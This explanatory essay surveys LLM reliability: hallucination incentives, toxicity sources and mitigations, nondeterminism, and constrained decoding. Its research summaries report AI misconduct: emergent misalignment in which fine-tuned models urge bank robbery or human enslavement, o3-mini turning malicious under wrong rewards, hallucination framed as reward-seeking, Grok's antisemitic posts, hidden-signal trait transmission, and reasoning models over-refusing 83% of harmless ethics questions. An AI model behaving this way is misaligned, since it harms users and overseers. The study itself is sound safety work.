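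OpenAI's researchers have made the best-known case against rewarding guesses, but the company's newest models guess more often. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October. GPT-6.2 Astra was nevertheless second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so knowing more facts is evidently a separate skill from recognizing the limits of one's knowledge.

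Small differences between reports may reflect changes in the test. In September, before the update, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% for Argon. The later figures were 4% and 48%. The questions are also meant to be hard, so the rates are a poor measure of how often an assistant errs on everyday requests.

The low rates for Google's models do show that a developer can train a leading model to guess far less. In the September test, Argon's accuracy was five points below that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, perhaps because it gave up some lucky guesses, though other differences between the models could also explain the drop. The scoring system made up for the lower accuracy. AA-Omniscience now counts towards Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, and the firm attributed Argon's gains there partly to fewer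 hallucinations. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, since a prominent leaderboard now penalizes errors in its headline score.

### Are they just guesses?

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes models seem mad or incomprehensible. He compares them to a pupil in an exam who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin. The pupil could write "Thomas Edison", because a guess might be right and there is no penalty if it's wrong. A pupil who hadn't learned the material could even invent a whole essay, including a made-up historian. Most people don't, because the tiny chance of a better mark isn't worth the embarrassment. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model, and its training consists of trillions of guesses about the next token.

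Alexander therefore asks why models sometimes do not hallucinate, and credits post-training. Alexander also sees the errors as a failure of alignment, in which a capable system pursues the reward it was given instead of what its users want. The essay rejects the view that the errors show blind pattern-matching and argues that models know what they are doing, citing findings that features related to deception are active while a model makes something up.

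The account fits much of the evidence. Models abstain more when researchers raise the penalty for wrong answers, so they must have some information about how reliable their answers are. But Alexander's claim that training doesn't punish wrong guesses is too simple. It is true of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, but pretraining does punish them, through the cross-entropy loss. A base model with no information about a birthday therefore does best by giving every date the same probability, which accurately expresses its ignorance. The false statement appears when the software picks one date and prints it as a fact.

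The comparison with a pupil also assumes that the model can tell a guess from a memory. In the Karpathy example, the internal signal for a known name was active when the model didn't have the answer, which looks more like misplaced recognition than bluffing. The negative scores at high penalties also suggest that models misjudge what they know. A model that guessed whenever it expected to gain points, and judged its chances well, would have stopped guessing when the penalty for an error was nine times the reward for a right answer. None of the four models stopped soon enough. Activity in the deception features doesn't by itself show that a model intends to mislead, since a feature that researchers label "deception" might also respond to fiction or to any text the model treats as untrue.

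Both kinds of error probably occur, and they need different remedies. Better incentives can stop a model from giving answers it already treats as doubtful, but where it treats familiarity as knowledge, it must first learn to distinguish the two.

### Whether people believe the errors

People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so they are less likely to spot a false one than a teacher questioning a pupil. The way the model writes can also make a false answer more convincing.

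Liao and Sundar tested this in a study published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* and described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026, Penn State University). They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in either a highly conversational reply or a plainer one.

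People who got the conversational reply found the information more credible, even when it was absurd. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers think this is because a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also makes people trust true answers more. If it does, the style makes people believe both true and false answers more, without making them worse at telling the two apart. The harm would then depend on how often the assistant is wrong.

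The study also compared ways of encouraging people to check information. Some participants saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and some had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, which showed them whether evidence supported the claim. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

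*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a similar effect of tone when people used a chatbot to search for information. A warmer chatbot made users more likely to agree with its wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Whether they used those tools depended mainly on the person, since some users always checked and others never did.

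## Where toxic text comes from and what removes it

Users can usually recognize an insult or a threat, but they often can't tell that an answer is false. A base model writes abuse mainly because its training text contains abuse written by people, and likelihood training rewards it for predicting slurs in that text just as it does for any other words. By contrast, a base model trained only on true statements would still write some false ones.

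GPT-2 learned from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 4.3% of these pages were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from some offensive forums. At least 63,000 of the pages had appeared on forums that Reddit restricted or banned. A model that matched this text perfectly would write toxic pages at the same rate.

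Gehman and colleagues measured toxicity with Google's Perspective API, a program trained on online comments that people had rated. Under its definition, a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 is rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but isn't necessarily more abusive. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores at least 0.5.

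### How a harmless prompt can lead to abuse

The opening of a sentence can fit many kinds of text, and a well-trained model's prediction is in effect an average over them:

risk of abuse = Σ (probability of each source, given the prompt) × (rate of abuse in that source)

Suppose a harmless opening comes from a news article 95% of the time and from a hostile forum 5% of the time. If the next sentence is abusive in 0.1% of the articles and 40% of the forum posts, the overall chance of an abusive sentence is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the forum posts, even though the forum is the less likely source.

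The risk can then grow as the model writes. If it picks a sneering word that is 20 times as common in the forum as in the news, the probability that the text is a forum post rises from 5% to 51%, and the risk of abuse in the next sentence rises to about 21%. An abusive prompt raises both probabilities from the start. *GLaM* (2021), which describes an early large model from Google, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

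### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity, cut each in half, and used the first halves as prompts. About 77,000 of the prompts were non-toxic by Perspective's score and 22,000 were toxic. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, using nucleus sampling.

The "expected maximum toxicity" is the score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. A second measure is how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

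| Model | Expected maximum, harmless prompts | At least one toxic, harmless prompts | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | At least one toxic, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 0.78 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% | 0.75 | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 0.75 | 87% |

GPT-3 had over a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 tested here, but its output was no less toxic. GPT-3's developers had designed its training text to resemble GPT-2's.

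The figure of 48% doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's output was toxic. If each continuation is toxic with probability p, the chance of at least one in 25 is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

which reaches 48% when p is only 2.6%. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with the same model and found that about 4.2% were toxic after harmless prompts. If every prompt carried that risk, 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. The lower figure that Gehman and colleagues measured suggests that the risk is concentrated in a minority of prompts, although the replication used only some of the original ones.

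### Newer models

These were all base models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared two newer open models with versions their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.6% | 62.8% |
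| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.7% | 79.3% |

Post-training removed most of the toxicity after harmless prompts but much less of it after toxic ones. The paper doesn't define its percentages clearly, so they are more useful for comparing these models with each other than with GPT-2.

Further training can also reverse some of the improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models made from them, using 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, average toxicity was 17.7 for the original models, 31.4 after reinforcement learning for reasoning and 41.9 after fine-tuning on written reasoning. An instruction not to write anything toxic reduced the average to 13.5 for the original models, but only to 40.9 for the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned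 models also refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the originals. The training had therefore made them worse at distinguishing what to refuse, not simply less inhibited.

Kini and colleagues found no separate toxicity results in the release reports for Qwen3, OpenAI o1 or Claude Opus 4.6, so there is little public data on how often the strongest models write abuse. Outside groups test commercial chatbots, but usually for how they handle hateful ideas. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, tested six chatbots in more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that all six sometimes failed to recognize or rebut such ideas. They did worst when summarizing documents, where some repeated arguments for a conspiracy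 theory without adding a warning. Claude had the highest score, 80 out of 100.

### Filtering the training text

If models learn abuse from their training text, one remedy is to remove the abusive text before training. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and one on each of three filtered versions of it. The last two columns show how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

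| Training text | Documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores above 0.2 removed | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores above 0.1 removed | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores above 0.05 removed | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Stricter filters reduced toxicity further but also removed a lot of harmless text. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but the strictest filter removed 78% of all documents. The model trained on the remaining text predicted ordinary text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with less than a third as many parameters.

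The filtered models became worse at predicting all kinds of text, but the loss rose more for text about actresses than about actors, more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white Americans' English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar pattern with other detoxification methods.

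The bias comes from the filtering classifier, which tends to give high toxicity scores to harmless texts containing words such as "gay" because those words appear often in abusive comments. If a filter removes half of the documents about a group but only 15% of documents overall, the group's share of the training text falls by about 41%. African-American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents to begin with.

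The same bias affects the measurements. Human raters judged most of the apparently toxic outputs from the strongly detoxified models non-toxic. Among the outputs that Perspective flagged from the most heavily filtered model, 30% contained the word "gay". The filtered models were therefore less toxic than the table suggests, and filtering further to lower the score might remove more harmless text without preventing much abuse.

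Filtering can also miss harmful influences that no reader would notice. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model with harmful tendencies wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still pick up the teacher's tendencies.

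### What preference training leaves in place

Developers more often leave some toxic text in the training data and teach the model afterwards not to write it. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training reduces

L = − log σ( β · log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β · log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

Here y₊ is the preferred continuation, y₋ is the rejected one, π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

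Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what this does inside GPT-2 Medium. Each layer contains thousands of stored vectors, each of which makes certain tokens more likely when the text so far triggers it. The researchers found 128 vectors associated with toxic language, some promoting swear words and others insults such as "idiots". Subtracting one of these vectors as the model wrote lowered its average toxicity score on especially difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

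They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the network's internal activations so that they triggered the vectors less often. When the researchers made just seven of the vectors easier to trigger, toxicity returned to 0.458, about its original level.

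In this model, preference training bypassed the ability to write abuse without removing it. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the method discourages large departures from the original model. Because of that restraint, even ideal training only rescales the original probabilities. None of them reaches zero, so the training cannot guarantee that a model will never write abuse. If 4% of a model's answers are toxic and training multiplies their odds by e⁻⁵, the share falls to 0.028%, or about one answer in 3,600.

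GPT-2 Medium is small and old, and a modern assistant gets far more post-training, so its internal changes may differ. But the result could explain why later fine-tuning can bring back abusive text that developers thought they had eliminated.

### When toxic training text helps

If post-training can only suppress toxicity, it may work better on a model that represents toxicity clearly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean C4 text constant as they added 4chan text. The table shows average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a model trained only on C4 and one whose training text was 10% 4chan.

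| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction not to be toxic | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic at first than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every treatment. After DPO, the two models predicted ordinary text about equally well, so the 4chan model's lower toxicity did not come with weaker general ability.

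Li and colleagues explain this by the way networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure how entangled a concept i is by its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length one. At 0, a change to one concept leaves the others alone, and at 1 it changes another concept just as much. In a tiny artificial network, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. A model that has seen very little abuse may therefore be unable to suppress it without disturbing something else. Simple classifiers could also detect toxic text somewhat more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan.

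With DPO, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% to 15% of the training data, and it rose again at 20%. The right amount for a large model could be quite different, and a developer who releases a base model without post-training would still do better to leave the toxic text out. But most users never see the base model, so Welbl and colleagues' tests of base models are a poor guide to how toxic the finished assistant will be.

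### Emergent misalignment

A model can also produce hostile text after fine-tuning on text that contains no hostility. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and some produced claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

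Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was just as susceptible.

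Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. When the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became more malicious in general. A reward is a number, with no hostile text to imitate, so the model must have drawn on something it had already learned.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect on misalignment. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o produce malicious responses, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The written reasoning of some retrained reasoning models contained references to a "bad boy" persona.

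Personas would also explain why a narrow lesson spreads. In a model's training text, a character who gives harmful advice is more likely to be a villain than a helpful assistant. Making the villain more prominent is an easy way for the network to fit the new examples, but it also affects the model's answers on every other subject. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, searched a million web documents for related text, and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions in a model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning, which is stronger evidence that they are a cause and not a by-product.

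This explanation is still incomplete. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment affects some questions much more than others, and that the model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its personas apart. It proposes repeating the fine-tuning while preserving the differences between personas, to see whether the assistant still becomes harmful.

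The damage can be easy to repair. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment in OpenAI's tests. But if the features already exist after pretraining, this repair probably makes the toxic persona inactive again without deleting it.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

An assistant can also turn abusive without any further training. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, where it answers users publicly.

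xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on an update to software "upstream" of the bot, which it said was independent of the language model, in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update was active for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, it had restored an old instruction that led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that another instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

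This explanation is technically plausible. The software adds instructions like these to the text the model reads before it answers, so they can change every reply without changing the network's parameters. If that text also includes hateful posts, an instruction to match their tone strengthens language models' existing tendency to do so.

This explanation is also convenient for xAI because it implies that the model itself was not at fault. The company had given a similar explanation two months earlier, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial after an update on May 14. As US lawmakers recalled in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), xAI attributed that incident to an "unauthorized modification" and promised new checks on changes to Grok's instructions. The promised checks did not prevent the July posts.

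Removing the old code may not have solved the whole problem either. Grok came last in the Anti-Defamation League's tests later that year, scoring 21 out of 100, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. The tests mostly measured how well a chatbot rebuts hateful claims, so the low score suggests that Grok's weaknesses went beyond one faulty update, but it doesn't show that Grok was still praising Hitler.

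### Is the autoregressive method to blame?

LeCun's claim that autoregressive models can't be made non-toxic is correct only in the strict sense that training can make an insult extremely rare but not impossible, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. How rare insults become depends far more on the training data and the instructions than on the order in which the model writes.

Gehman and colleagues showed the effect of data by continuing GPT-2's training on about 150,000 more web documents. One copy got only harmless documents and another only toxic ones. Both copies kept the same network, left-to-right order and likelihood objective.

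| Further training | At least one toxic text in 25, no prompt | At least one toxic text in 25, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 48% |
| Harmless documents | 9% | 23% |
| Toxic documents | 93% | 77% |

Likelihood training contributes to toxic output because its objective has no term for harm. Preference training adds one, and it reduced toxicity in models that still generated text from left to right. But a different objective doesn't prevent harm if it rewards the wrong thing, as when reinforcement learning made o3-mini malicious.

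The left-to-right order probably matters least. It can make abusive output worse, because the basic loop can't delete an insult and the next prediction builds on it. But a diffusion model trained on the same pages would also learn to reproduce the abuse in them, since it has a similar training objective.

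## Why the same prompt can give different answers

Repeatability is the least demanding kind of control, since the output can be false, abusive or badly formatted as long as it is always the same. Popular chatbots don't provide even this. For *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 prompts that call for a list, such as a request for five robot vacuum cleaners suitable for apartments with pets. They sent each prompt to each chatbot 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States. Two answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt had different first items 32% of the time.

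Answers can vary for several reasons, each with its own remedy.

| Source of variation | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling of tokens | Greedy decoding, or a fixed seed |
| A new model version or new hidden instructions | Keeping a fixed copy of both |
| Different search results | Turning off search, or saving the pages |
| Rounding in the network's arithmetic | Software that always adds numbers in the same order |

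People who use a chatbot's website can apply almost none of these remedies. The three sites in the study don't let them set the temperature, and turning off search might not help much. When two ChatGPT answers came from the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists had an average similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.73 for all pairs of answers to the same prompt.

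### Rounding at temperature zero

A developer who uses a model through a programming interface can turn off search and set the temperature to zero, but the output still varies. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs at temperature zero in about 24% of exact repeats with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B.

No random choice is involved at temperature zero, so the probabilities themselves must differ slightly between runs. The differences come from rounding. Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits, and the result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

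(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact value of 0.1 + 10²⁰ has 22 digits. An ordinary floating-point number can't hold that many, so the computer rounds the sum to 10²⁰ and the 0.1 disappears. This also happens with smaller numbers if a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 has the same result. But if it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

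The order varies because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, ruled out the common explanation that the order varies because a GPU's many cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

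Suppose one step in the network has to add up 1,000 numbers for each request. On a busy server, each core can do the whole sum for one request. On a quiet server, that would leave most cores idle, so the software may split the sum into four parts of 250, give each part to a different core, and then add the four subtotals. This is faster, but the rounding happens at different points. One user's result therefore depends on how many other people are using the server.

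Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the experts have limited capacity, so the choice of expert for one user's token can depend on the other users' tokens in the batch.

Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that they matter when two tokens are almost tied. If one token has a probability of 40.01% and another 39.99%, a small difference can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the text can change too.

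Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on.

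Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but a flipped token can also change whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version could each change a model's output under greedy decoding. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on could lead to a different line of reasoning and change the model's accuracy.

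Because the model generates text from left to right, one changed token can alter everything after it. This order doesn't cause the rounding differences, since other kinds of network would have them too on the same servers.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing "batch-invariant" GPU routines, which always add the numbers for a request in the same order, whatever the batch size. For example, the software always splits a sum of 1,000 numbers into three parts of 256 and one of 232, even when a different split would keep more cores busy. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

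The fix makes the server slower. In a test with 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, which is 62% longer than the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, then built a deterministic mode on the batch-invariant routines. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), SGLang reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

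*LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens with fast routines, verifies them, and goes back to an earlier point if the check fails. It does this only for requests that need repeatable output, so the total overhead depends on how many such requests there are.

Batch-invariant routines guarantee identical results only if the model, the software and the type of chip also stay the same, but they don't require a temperature of zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable, while batch-invariant software does the same for the arithmetic. Developers can therefore have repeatable output without the higher risk of loops that comes with greedy decoding.

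Repeatable arithmetic is also useful in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the model's answers and another updates the network. Because of rounding, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the reward collapse partway through training. Matching the two programs' arithmetic exactly prevented the collapse, as did a standard statistical correction. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that exact matching made training 2.4 times slower.

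vLLM, another open-source program for running models, now offers a batch-invariant mode for ordinary use as well. Its documentation, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, describes the mode as a beta feature that users have to switch on and that may reduce speed. The developers have verified it on dozens of open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who runs one of these models on their own hardware can therefore get repeatable output in late 2026.

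Companies that sell access to their own models promise less. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, but says in its guide only that the system "will make a best effort" and that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Each response includes a "fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI alters its server configuration, which may happen a few times a year. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, warns that it is "not uncommon" for responses to vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. OpenAI may also be phasing out the setting. A developer notes in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company has deprecated it in Chat Completions, its older interface, and doesn't offer it in the newer one, Responses.

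### Changes from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff checked the answers by hand and counted a chatbot as consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and when they asked the question in different ways. Its 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

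Full Fact's finding is compatible with the much higher variation that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found. Full Fact ignored differences in wording that didn't affect the substance, whereas Busch-Geertsema and colleagues counted every change in the first item of a list, even if both items were good suggestions. They also found that answers to objective questions were more stable than answers to subjective ones.

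Questions of judgement allow more precise measurements of drift. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations rate 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. Each configuration rated them twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, always in a new chat.

| Comparison of two ratings of the same action | Average difference in points |
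|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day, identical prompt | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Chatbots from different companies, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

Two ratings from the same chatbot differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more when they were a day apart. Vasilyev thinks this was mainly because the 40 actions appeared in a new order each day, since one more day of news could hardly change how a chatbot rates a years-old policy. The difference grew slowly after the first day. For every chatbot except Mistral's, ratings 25 days apart were still closer to each other than to same-day ratings from another company's chatbot.

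Some of the larger shifts came from changes in the service. In late September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chatbot, and the chatbot's average confidence in its ratings dropped from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. The most visible sign of the change was a renamed menu option. Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff on six days, and its comments were about 16% longer on those days. This suggests that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name. Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5. At its highest effort setting, it gave 14% of the actions a score of zero on those days, compared with less than 3% on other days. The published version of its hidden instructions hadn't changed, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

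A chatbot's overall tendencies can be more stable than any single answer. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) tracked which brands a chatbot recommended over several weeks. In 183 cases, the chatbot mentioned a brand in all or none of its first twelve answers to a question. In November, 178 of these were unchanged, and none had switched from always to never or the reverse. Most of the changes were among brands it mentioned only some of the time. For example, ClickUp appeared in 69% of answers about project management software, then in 59% three weeks later. Asking a question several times can therefore show more about what a chatbot tends to recommend than asking it once.

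### Repeated errors and small changes of wording

A repeatable system can give the same false answer every time. A chatbot could consistently make some of the errors that Full Fact found, such as presenting a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

Repeatability can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 51% as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 49%. With plain sampling, a user who asks several times will probably see both answers and notice the problem. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant software, the answer is always "Sydney", so the check that Kalai and colleagues used, which withholds an answer if two attempts disagree, would never withhold it. A developer who wants both repeatability and this check has to sample each attempt with a different fixed seed.

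The guarantee also covers only the exact prompt. If a user changes one word, the system may give a different answer and repeat that one just as reliably. In the tests of GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs rose from 24% to 57% when the researchers made small changes to the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 9% to 27%. Many of these outputs may have differed only in wording, so the figures don't measure how often the substance changed.

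Accuracy can change as well. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 9% with the worst phrasing of the prompt and 55% with the best. That model dates from 2023, and newer ones are probably less sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger size, fine-tuning on example answers, and including examples in the prompt all reduced sensitivity. However, a trivial change to the prompt could strongly affect how a model combined its words internally, even when the answer stayed the same.

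*When Stability Fails* (March 2026) gave models the results of a gene experiment and asked for the 20 most important genes among a set of borderline cases. It used two prompts with nearly the same meaning and identical data. Some models gave almost the same list for both prompts, while others gave lists with hardly any genes in common. The lists could differ this much even when each prompt produced a highly stable list over repeated runs, so a scientist who repeated only one of the prompts would have had no reason to doubt the result.

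## Guaranteeing the form of an output

A program that reads a model's output can often handle answers that vary from run to run, but one missing bracket may crash it. Constrained decoding can guarantee that every finished output obeys a formal rule. It slows generation somewhat and can change which of the valid outputs the model writes.

### How constrained decoding works

Suppose a program needs a whole number named x in JSON, such as {"x": 42}. The software first turns this requirement into a finite automaton, a set of states connected by arrows. Each arrow is labeled with the tokens that lead from one state to the next. If every symbol is one token and we leave out negative numbers, the automaton allows the following:

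| Text so far | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | { |
| { | "x" |
| {"x" | : |
| {"x": | any digit |
| {"x": 4 | any digit or } |
| {"x": 42} | end of text |

After the colon, the model might give a quotation mark a probability of 40%, "null" 20%, "4" 30% and "7" 10%. Only the two digits are legal, so the software masks the other tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity. Softmax then gives them a probability of exactly zero, which it never does otherwise. The digits' original probabilities totalled 40%, so dividing each by 0.4 gives "4" 75% and "7" 25%. The software picks one, follows the matching arrow and repeats the process. The end-of-text token is legal only once the object is complete, so the model can't stop early.

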